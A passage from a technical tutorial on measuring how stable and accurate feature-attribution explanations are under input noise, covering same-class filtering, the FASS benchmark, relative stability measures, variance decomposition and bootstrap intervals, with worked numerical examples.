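4. Keep a copy only if the detector predicts the same class and its confidence in an attack moves by at most 0.05. Keep at most five copies per record.
5. Explain the original and the kept copies, and compare the explanations.

For example, if the middle half of traffic rates lies between 200 and 1,200, the interquartile range is 1,000 and the noise has a scale of 10. Replacing the comparison in step 5 with a removal test on each kept copy would measure the variance of accuracy instead of input stability.

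The limit on confidence matters for that test. Suppose noise lowers the score for "attack" from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the predicted class. Removing features can then lower the score by at most 0.55, so the score drop may shrink even if the explanation is as good as before. Clipping is a weaker safeguard. It keeps each feature within its usual range but doesn't preserve the relations between features, so the average packet size can still end up above the maximum packet size.

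Of a possible 500 copies per detector, Tolay kept 480 for a single decision tree, 471 for the random forest and 463 for XGBoost. These counts don't show how often the noise changed the prediction, because Tolay kept at most five copies per record, so a record on which five of ten candidates passed counts the same as one on which all ten did.

### Why a changed prediction is a separate problem

If noise changes a malware detector's verdict from "malicious" to "harmless", the explanation should change too, because the features that supported the first verdict are unlikely to support the second. Counting that change as instability wrongly attributes a change in the model's prediction to the explanation method.

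The score drop has the same problem. Suppose the score for "malicious" falls from 0.95 on the original app to 0.30 on a noisy copy. If the evaluator keeps tracking that class, even a perfect explanation can produce a drop of at most 0.30 on the copy. Tracking the new class removes this limit, but then the drops for the original and the copy measure explanations of different predictions. Either way, the spread reflects the model's instability as well as the explanations' instability.

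The usual solution is to keep only the noisy copies on which the prediction holds. Retention is the share kept. Repetto and colleagues describe no such filter and applied their changes to every test image. JPEG compression reduced the networks' accuracy on skin lesion images from 91–93% to 72–83%, so some of the change they measured in explanations must have come from changed predictions. Reduced contrast left accuracy at 90% or more, so those results are easier to interpret.

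### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark, FASS, around this filter. They changed each image in five ways, at one strength each:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- brightness multiplied by 1.5
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1
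- JPEG compression at quality 40

FASS keeps a pair of images only if the network's top class is the same for both. It then measures the similarity of their explanations in three ways. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in the two heat maps. Rank agreement compares the order of all 150,528 attributions (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), rescaled so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 no relation and 0 the reverse. Top-100 overlap divides the number of features that appear in both top-100 lists by the number that appear in at least one. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three.

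Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested IG, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. They applied them to four image networks and three datasets: 40,000 images from ImageNet, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and up to 30,000 everyday scenes from a collection called COCO. These were the results for ImageNet (higher is more stable):

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
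|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| IG | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order of the overall scores was the same on the other two datasets. An overlap of 0.314 means the two lists share about 48 of their 100 features, while IG's 0.060 means about 11. Grad-CAM's maps start from a coarse 7 × 7 grid, which probably smooths out small changes.

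The three columns average to the overall score only if the rank agreement figures are already rescaled, and on that scale unrelated rankings would score 0.5. The rankings for LIME, IG and GradientSHAP are therefore much closer to unrelated than to agreement, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take LIME's 0.582 as a sign that it preserves the order of features comparatively well.

There is a more serious problem with the retention figures. The highest rate that any network reached was 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for Gaussian noise and 11.7% for JPEG. These maximums average about 41%, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) lists retention for each network separately, and averaging over the four networks gives:

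| Dataset | Rotation | Gaussian noise | Shift | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55% | 71% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 20% | 0.2% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| COCO | 58% | 76% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The 63.3% figure is the average for rotation and Gaussian noise only. ImageNet's average retention over all five changes is about 25%. The published averages for CIFAR-10 and COCO include all five, so the 63.3% figure is not comparable with them.

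Some of the individual rates are also hard to believe. According to the table, shifting a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph by 20 pixels changes the prediction more than 99.9% of the time. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left at the edge confuses the networks, but rotation also leaves black corners, and more than half of the predictions did not change under it. The JPEG rates look equally odd compared with the results of Repetto and colleagues, whose networks still classified at least 72% of compressed images correctly, although their images and compression settings were different. An error in the code or the tables seems more likely than that the networks are this fragile.

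For COCO, the researchers replaced each network's final layer with a new one for 80 classes and apparently never trained it, so the networks' predictions may mean little. The detailed results also differ from the summary. They give Grad-CAM an overall score of 0.81 on ImageNet instead of 0.722, and on COCO they place LIME slightly ahead of GradientSHAP instead of well behind it.

The most usable part of FASS is therefore ImageNet under rotation and Gaussian noise. Averaged over the four networks, the overall scores there were:

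| Method | Rotation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| IG | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM's lead is large under both, so it probably doesn't depend on the doubtful rates. Scores may be lower under rotation simply because rotation moves objects in the image. If the dog in a photograph moves, a correct heat map moves with it, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts this as a change. Gajjar, in *FASS.app*, lists a step that aligns the original and altered inputs before the comparison, but the paper describes no such step. Score drops avoid the problem because the evaluator measures each one on its own copy, without matching pixels between images. They also avoid the need to match words between paraphrases, which may differ in length.

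### Alternatives to a same-class filter

A filter treats a copy that barely keeps its class as fully comparable and one that barely loses it as worthless. One alternative is to judge the change in the explanation relative to some other change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure of robustness divides it by the distance between the two inputs. This assumes that a model behaves similarly on inputs that are close together, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues criticise in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022). They propose three measures of relative stability, which divide by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. The input version is

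$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \frac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

where $e(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, $x'$ is a noisy copy, the inner divisions work feature by feature, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable explanation. Percentage changes make it possible to compare methods whose attributions have very different sizes.

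Percentage changes also give too much weight to features that hardly matter. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 changes by 900%, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 changes by only 20%. A sparse explanation, with most weights at or near zero, can therefore look extremely unstable. Because the formula takes the maximum over all copies, its value can rise but never fall as the evaluator draws more of them.

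Dividing by the change in output has another weakness, because a model can reach almost the same output for different reasons. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1.00, 0.99) has an output of 1.00 and a gradient of (1, 0), since only the larger variable matters. Noise that raises $x_2$ to 1.01 changes the output to 1.01 and the gradient to (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, but dividing a complete change of explanation by an output change of 0.01 makes the method look very unstable. The representation version may reflect the change in what the model relies on, but it requires access to the model's internals, and its value can depend on which layer the evaluator picks.

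In practice, relative stability is still used with the filter. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which evaluates explanations of models that recognise human activities from skeleton data, applies the input and output versions of the measure only to noisy copies that leave the prediction unchanged.

Kiourti and colleagues instead change what counts as a similar input. In their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, a copy $\tilde{x}$ is similar to $x$ if

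$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the model's raw score for the predicted class $y$, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ set the permitted differences in output and input. The measure is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of such copies, so lower is more stable.

The copies come from a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, here about 1,500 duplicates of the input. Each input needs its own generator, which takes 46 seconds to train for a small colour image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

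Kiourti and colleagues tested well-trained and badly trained classifiers of digits, small photographs and X-rays. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both kinds of classifier. The order changed under an older measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked IG last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the badly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues take the consistent order as evidence that their measure reflects the quality of the explanation method rather than that of the model.

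A fixed order could also partly reflect which methods produce large numbers, because the measure uses raw distances between attributions. Halving every number in an explanation halves its score and makes it look twice as stable. Repetto and colleagues' results show how much scale can matter. They compared Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an input. For one network under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ was more stable by structural similarity (0.78 against 0.61), but its raw distance was almost three times as large.

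The limit on the output is also looser in practice than its definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large $\delta$ and rely on a separate training term to keep the predicted class, so the method works much like a filter that keeps only copies with the same predicted class. As printed, the training penalty for the output disappears only once the score has fallen by at least $\delta$, so it pushes copies away from the original output instead of keeping them near it. Even a strict limit would not solve the problem of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where the outputs are nearly equal but the reasons for them differ.

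Measuring accuracy on each copy handles that case. Infidelity, calculated with tiny changes to the input, is zero for both gradients because each correctly describes the model at its own point. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to assume that similar outputs require similar explanations. Filtering by class and confidence is still useful because it keeps the score drops on a similar scale.

### How filtering can bias a comparison

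The filter keeps the copies on which the model is steadiest, and explanations may vary less there too. Here is an invented example. Two detectors examine the same 100 apps, with many noisy copies of each. For 50 clear-cut apps, the variance of the score drop is 0.01 for both detectors. For 50 borderline apps, it is 0.09 for both. Detector A keeps its prediction on every copy. Detector B keeps it on every copy of the clear-cut apps but on only a fifth of the copies of the borderline ones. If the evaluator weights each app by the number of copies kept, the average variances are

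$$A: \frac{50 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 0.09}{100} = 0.05 \qquad B: \frac{50 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.09}{60} \approx 0.023$$

A's and B's explanations are equally variable on every app, but B's seem less than half as variable as A's because B's predictions change more easily under noise.

This bias arises in comparisons between models, datasets, or kinds and sizes of noise. It doesn't affect comparisons of explanation methods on one model, because the filter depends only on the model and all methods are judged on the same noisy copies. Even then, the results describe only the copies kept.

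In the FASS results, the share of predictions each network kept helps show whether setting aside changed predictions explains a difference in stability. Under rotation on ImageNet, IG was most stable for ViT-B/16, a transformer, with a score of 0.497, followed by ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, with 0.483. But ViT-B/16 kept only 36% of its predictions and ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 68%, so selection could easily account for such a small lead. Under Gaussian noise, all four networks kept between 70% and 73%, and ViT-B/16 still scored 0.768 against at most 0.642 for the others, so selection is unlikely to explain that lead.

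Evaluators should therefore report retention alongside the variance for every combination of model and noise. When comparing models, they can also restrict the test to copies on which every model keeps its own prediction, and weight each original input equally however many of its copies remain. In the example, weighting each app equally would give both detectors 0.05. Equal weighting cannot help when an input has no remaining copies. Tolay had one such record for the random forest and two for XGBoost.

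They should also repeat the test at several noise sizes. Tolay used 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 of the interquartile range, and measured how far the five highest-ranked features overlapped before and after the noise:

| Detector | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.859 |
| Decision tree | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.822 |
| XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.749 |

At the smallest noise size, 0.005, the random forest and the decision tree are practically tied. The random forest's advantage appears only as the noise grows, so testing only at that size would not have revealed it.

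Testing several noise sizes is still necessary when the noise is tuned to a target such as 95% retention. Tuning keeps the filter's effect small, but a fragile model then receives weaker noise than a robust one, which may make its explanations look stable. With a fixed size, the models receive equal noise but differ in retention. Plotting both variance and retention against noise size lets a reader see whether noise size or retention explains a difference between models.

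The main obstacle is computing time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that explaining 50 noisy copies of each of 100 images, with 200 integration steps per explanation, takes a million forward and backward passes through the network. Three noise sizes would take three million, not counting any removal tests. Since checking whether a prediction holds takes only one forward pass, an evaluator can first measure retention at many noise sizes, then calculate explanations at a few of them.

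## Calculating the variance of accuracy under noise

The score drop measures the accuracy of one explanation, and the noise recipe supplies the copies to measure it on. Combining them takes five steps:

1. Choose $n$ inputs and make $m$ noisy copies of each that keep the model's prediction.
2. Run the explanation method on every copy.
3. Remove the top $k$ features of each explanation from its own copy, and record the score drop $D_{ij}$ for copy $j$ of input $i$.
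4. Calculate the mean and the variance of the drops for each input.
5. Average the means and the variances over the inputs.

In symbols:

$$\bar D_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{ij} \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(D_{ij} - \bar D_i\right)^2 \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

$V$ is the variance of accuracy, and the average of the $\bar D_i$ is the average accuracy. Dividing by $m$ would slightly underestimate the variance because the drops lie closer to their own average than to the average over all possible copies. Dividing by $m-1$ corrects this.

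The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. Suppose there are two noisy copies of each of two apps, and the drops are 0.2 and 0.8 for the first app and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. Averaging over the apps first gives 0.5 for both copies, so the variance appears to be zero, although the accuracy for each app differs by 0.6 between copies. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports the same effect in image classifiers, where averaging over the dataset hid considerable variation in the accuracy of single explanations.

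### Standard deviation, coefficient of variation and low quantiles

Variance is in squared units, so its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read. Over many inputs, a report can give either the average standard deviation or the square root of the average variance $V$. If one input has a standard deviation of 0.02 and another has 0.30, the average standard deviation is 0.16, but the square root of $V$ is 0.21. The square root of $V$ gives more weight to the inputs whose accuracy varies most, so a report should state which summary it uses.

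A standard deviation can hide rare failures. Suppose one method has a drop of 0.70 on nine copies and 0.10 on the tenth, while another has 0.46 on five copies and 0.82 on the other five. Both have a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.19, but only the first produces a nearly useless explanation. The standard deviation also rises when a method does unusually well on a few copies, and that isn't a reason to avoid the method.

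The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It allows comparisons between measures with different scales, but it is unreliable when the mean is close to zero. It also depends on whether the evaluator reports the drop in score or the score that remains. Suppose the original score is 1 and the drops average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The coefficient is then 0.06 for the drop and 0.50 for the remaining score.

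In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) advise researchers who search for circuits to report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. In their own results, circuits had an average error of 0.440 when they resampled the data and 0.150 when they paraphrased the prompts. Multiplying each mean by its coefficient gives standard deviations of roughly 0.054 and 0.020, so the error varied more under resampling. But the coefficient was slightly lower under resampling, at 0.123 compared with 0.134, because the mean error was so much higher.

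A low quantile describes the bad cases directly. The 10th percentile, for example, is the drop that 90% of copies exceed. It doesn't measure how bad the remaining 10% are, and it is very uncertain when there are few copies. Pooling the copies of all inputs before taking the quantile is also a problem, because some inputs may allow only small drops whatever the ranking. Taking the quantile for each input separately avoids this.

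### Separating the sources of spread

Score drops can differ because the inputs differ, because noise changes the copies, or because the explanation method involves random sampling. The law of total variance splits the total into these parts. If $x$ is the input and $\varepsilon$ the noise,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid x]\big)}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid x, \varepsilon]\big)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid x, \varepsilon)\big]}_{\text{explanation method}}$$

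*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) split the variance of a language model's test scores into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers.

Here is an invented example with two apps, two noisy copies of each, and two runs of the explanation method on each copy:

| | Drops on copy 1 | Drops on copy 2 | Average for the app |
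|---|---|---|---|
| App 1 | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.67 |
| App 2 | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.37 |

Each variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of values, so the parts add up exactly. The two runs on each copy differ from their average by 0.02, so the explanation method contributes a variance of 0.0004. The averages of an app's two copies differ from the app's average by 0.05, so the noise contributes 0.0025. The apps' averages differ from the overall average by 0.15, so the inputs contribute 0.0225. The total is 0.0254, and the inputs account for 89% of it. An evaluator who pooled all eight drops would report a standard deviation of 0.16, whereas noise alone produces one of 0.05.

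With real data, the evaluator estimates the variance that comes from the explanation method itself by running the method repeatedly on one noisy copy, and preferably on a few more in case that copy is unusual. This variance is zero for the plain gradient and IG, but $s_i^2$ includes it for LIME and SHAP. If LIME's drops have a variance of 0.010 across copies with one run each, and 0.006 across repeated runs on a single copy, then input noise accounts for about 0.004. Averaging the drops from $R$ runs on each copy divides the method's variance by $R$.

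*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also uses repeated runs, comparing each change in an explanation with the change that a new random seed alone produces. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, so a change of the same size would be stronger evidence of an outside cause for SHAP than for LIME.

Some evaluations report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between the items scored. In the example it is 0.0225 / 0.0254, or 0.89. A high value means repeating the test would rank the apps in much the same order. A more diverse set of apps also raises the value, so a high one doesn't mean that accuracy varies little under noise.

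### Settings as a fourth source

Most explanation methods have settings that the user picks, such as the number of samples. Bansal and colleagues measured how much these choices affect accuracy. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. For each photograph they varied one setting, scored every resulting explanation, and calculated the standard deviation of the scores. They then averaged these over the photographs.

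They measured accuracy by deletion, insertion and localisation error, which is how badly the heat map misses the main object. Localisation error varied most, with an average standard deviation of about half its mean for the two ordinary classifiers. Heat maps could also look stable while their accuracy changed. For example, one method slides a square patch over the image and records how the classifier's score changes. Changing the patch's width by one pixel left the heat maps almost identical, but the localisation error had a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. But using localisation error assumes that the classifier looks at the object, so it is weaker evidence about descriptive accuracy than deletion and insertion, which varied less.

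Bansal and colleagues also compared the effect of changing a method's settings with the effect of changing its random seed. On images, LIME switches off patches of similar pixels, and the user chooses the number of patches. Varying that number changed LIME's insertion scores 130.5 times as much as varying the seed did. For Meaningful-Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction, changing the number of search steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed, and changing the strength of the blur had 16.6 times the effect.

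These ratios probably exaggerate the difference for a single image, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over the dataset before calculating the standard deviation. A new seed raises some scores and lowers others, so its effects largely cancel out in the average, whereas a new setting may shift most scores in the same direction. If the seed's effects are independent across 1,735 images, averaging shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of about 42. The ratio of 130.5 would then be consistent with a ratio of only about three for one image.

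The settings of the evaluation can matter just as much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way of scoring the features of sparse autoencoders, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. For one such score on a small language model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Averages again hid much of the instability. The mean of another score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the intraclass correlation of individual features' scores was only 0.15. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text.

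The user controls a setting but not the noise, so the setting's effect should be reported separately from $V$. The evaluator can repeat the whole calculation on the same noisy copies for each value a competent user might choose, then report how the mean and $V$ change.

### Keeping the original ranking or computing a new one

The five steps above compute a new ranking for every copy. The alternative is to explain only the original input and remove its top *k* features from each copy. The better choice depends on how the explanation will be used.

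Keeping the original ranking tests whether an explanation carries over to similar inputs. This matters to an analyst who studies one malicious app and then writes a rule to catch its variants. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses this protocol in its robust versions of insertion and deletion, which apply the original heat map to ten noisy copies of an image and average the scores. The same ten scores would also give a variance, but the measures don't include it.

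Computing a new ranking tests how accurate the explanation would have been if the analyst had received a slightly different copy of the input. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They explain ten altered versions of each node's surroundings and suggest using the change in average accuracy as an error bar. But this change is a shift in the mean, so it would be zero if accuracy rose by 0.1 on five versions and fell by 0.1 on the other five.

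Applying both protocols to the same copies is more informative than either one alone. In this invented example, the five copies belong to one app:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with original ranking | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.079 |
| Drop with new ranking | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.086 |
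| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

Most of the standard deviation of 0.086 under the new rankings must come from the model, not the explanation method, because the drops vary almost as much when the ranking never changes. The model responds more strongly to removals on some copies than on others. This variation affects both rows, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it and leaves the effect of explaining the copy afresh, here a small and steady gain of 0.02. The variation cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to both drops. If it multiplies them instead, for example because the copy has a lower starting score, the difference shrinks or grows as well.

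A positive difference means that the new ranking fits the copy better than the old one, so the explanation changed for a good reason. A negative difference means that the old ranking would have been more accurate, so the noise made the explanation worse. A difference near zero means that any change in the ranking had little effect on accuracy. Both rankings may still be equally poor, so the difference has to be reported with the average drop.

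Pairing helps in the same way when comparing two explanation methods, provided that both explain the same copies. For drops $D_A$ and $D_B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_A - D_B) = \mathrm{Var}(D_A) + \mathrm{Var}(D_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D_A, D_B)$$

If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller gives a reduction of one third for this case, but the formula yields one half. Wang calculates that two language models typically need to differ by 11 percentage points on a 164-question programming test for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

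### Choosing between an accurate method and a steady one

In the following invented example, the method with the best average also varies the most:

| Method | Score drops on five copies | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59, 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.016 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.80, 0.78, 0.40, 0.82, 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

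B is more accurate than A on four of the five copies and less accurate on the third. Which method is better depends on how much harm a bad explanation does. Suppose that a score drop below 0.5 counts as a failure, and that each failure does as much harm as reducing the score drop by $c$. A never fails, so its value is 0.61. B fails on one copy in five, so its value is $0.71 - 0.2c$. The two are equal at $c = 0.5$. For an analyst who reads hundreds of explanations to learn what a detector generally relies on, one bad list does little harm, so $c$ is small and B is better. If the analyst will delete a company's software because of a single explanation, $c$ is probably well above 0.5 and A is better.

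The analyst can also avoid choosing between the two methods in advance by running both on the app in question and using whichever ranking causes the larger drop in the removal test, which needs no correct answer for comparison. On these five copies that would give 0.80, 0.78, 0.61, 0.82 and 0.75, which average 0.75 and include no failure. This approach requires a second explanation per app. It is also affected by any flaw in the removal test, since it favours rankings that happen to benefit from an unsuitable replacement value.

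C has the lowest possible variance but is worthless. On every copy, the features that A and B pick lower the score at least four times as much as C's do, and no value of $c$ makes up for this, because C is below the threshold every time. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a similar point about explanations themselves, namely that one fixed random explanation never changes under noise.

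### How many copies and inputs are enough

Five copies are too few to choose between A and B for a single app. If one of the five fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The next table shows how quickly adding copies helps. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that the drops are normally distributed, and the last column is the chance that none of the copies comes from the worst tenth of cases.

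| Copies of one input | Typical error in its standard deviation | Chance of missing the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 24% | 35% |
| 30 | 13% | 4% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |

A statement about one particular input therefore needs 30 to 50 copies. Bounding the median takes fewer. Gan and colleagues use the fact that each independent draw is equally likely to fall above or below the median. They apply this to attributions, but it also works for score drops. With six copies, the chance that all six drops fall on the same side of the median is $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 3%. The range from the lowest drop to the highest therefore contains the median with about 97% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

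An average over many inputs needs fewer copies of each, because the errors partly cancel out. If all inputs were equally variable, 100 inputs with five copies each would be enough to estimate $V$ to within about 7%. For the average drop, Miller's analysis suggests adding copies only until the noise contributes much less than the differences between inputs. In the example with two apps, those differences contributed 0.0225 and everything else contributed 0.0029. Using ten copies per app instead of one would reduce the variance of the average by about 10%, but doubling the number of apps would halve it.

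Noisy copies of the same input resemble each other, so they don't count as independent observations. Tolay's test of intrusion detectors, for example, had up to 500 noisy copies per detector but only 100 independent records. Treating the copies as independent can make results look far more certain than they are. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

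A bootstrap over whole inputs gives a confidence interval that respects the groups:

1. Calculate the variance $s_i^2$ for each input.
2. Draw $n$ inputs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the variances of the inputs drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of a 95% interval.

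To compare two explanation methods, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and records the difference between their averages each time. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, one method's accuracy probably varies more than the other's.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* resamples whole inputs in this way 2,000 times. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples of 100 inputs to calculate intervals for an index of explanation stability. All 24 intervals were narrower than 0.065, which was small compared with the differences between models. A hundred inputs may therefore be enough to detect a clear difference, although score drops could need more if a few inputs are much more variable than the rest. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs, so they do not show whether the result would change with another kind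 of noise or another training run of the same model.

### RoSHAP and variation between retrained models

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, examine variation between training runs. Their method reports a distribution of attributions for each feature instead of a single number. It draws a new training set from the data with replacement, fits a new model, and calculates SHAP values on the records left out of that training set. It then adds up the absolute values for each feature and repeats the process many times. The distribution for feature $j$ yields a score:

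$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zeros scores 50. If its standard deviation rises to 5, the score falls to 20. If 40% of its totals are also zero, the score falls to 12.

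Xiang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 600 records and 1,000 features, of which only ten carried information about the label. Eight of those ten ranked among the top 12 with either 10 or 1,000 runs. A single SHAP run placed at most five there and gave no importance to the feature with the strongest signal.

So few runs can be enough because a feature's total sums contributions from many records. Such sums tend to follow a bell curve, which a mean and a standard deviation describe completely. The bell curve no longer fits when a few records dominate the sum, as happened in a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. For that dataset, Xiang and colleagues used 500 runs and estimated the shape of the distribution directly. Even in the artificial data, ten runs identified most of the informative features but did not measure their scores reliably. One feature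 scored 780 with ten runs and 339 with 1,000.

In RoSHAP, both the model and the explanation change from run to run, so it does not measure the variance of accuracy. In one test with an image classifier, the most important region of a photograph of a ship was the water in one run and the ship itself in another. Each explanation may have correctly described its own model. Likewise, the single SHAP run that gave the strongest feature no importance may have been accurate, if its model ignored that feature. RoSHAP, like ROAR, retrains the model, so it is more informative about the data (for example, which genes are worth testing in a laboratory) than about one deployed model.

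Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the score very sensitive to small spreads. The formula gives about 24 for A's score drops and about 3.5 for B's. If C's drops had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of zero, C would score 10 and rank above B, and at 0.0001 it would score 100 and rank above A. Reporting a distribution carries over to accuracy better than the formula does. A plot of each method's drops would clearly show that C is always poor and that B is usually the best but sometimes fails.

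## Comparing methods by average accuracy and spread

Several studies report both the average accuracy of explanations and how much that accuracy varies. Depending on the study, the variation comes from changing the input, the choice of inputs, the model's training data, or the prompts used to find a circuit. None of the studies calculates $V$, the variance of the score drop across noisy copies of one input, so a reader has to know what each spread describes before using it to choose a method.

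### Noise added to graphs and photographs

Graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph or a whole graph such as a molecule, suit this kind of test because researchers can build graphs for which they know the correct explanation. Yuan and colleagues used artificial graphs in which house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a large random graph. A node's class depends on whether it belongs to a house and on its position there, so they counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. Their accuracy score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen house edge above a randomly chosen edge that isn't part of a house. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

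They then randomly attached two extra nodes to each node's surroundings, leaving the house intact, and did this ten times. The "change" below is the size of the average change in accuracy, so a smaller number means a steadier method. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs.

| Method | BA-Shapes: accuracy | BA-Shapes: change | BA-Community: accuracy | BA-Community: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.924 | 0.187 | 0.836 | 0.124 |
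| GNNExplainer | 0.879 | 0.172 | 0.919 | 0.182 |
| GNN-GI | 0.837 | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.172 |
| PGExplainer | 0.715 | 0.052 | 0.684 | 0.118 |
| DeepLift | 0.570 | 0.043 | 0.419 | 0.084 |

GNN-LRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs, and GNN-GI is a simpler version based on gradients. GNNExplainer searches for the edges that matter most to one prediction, while PGExplainer trains a separate network to pick them. DeepLift divides the output by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

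DeepLift is the steadiest method on both datasets, but its accuracy is close to guessing on one and worse than guessing on the other, so it has little accuracy to lose.

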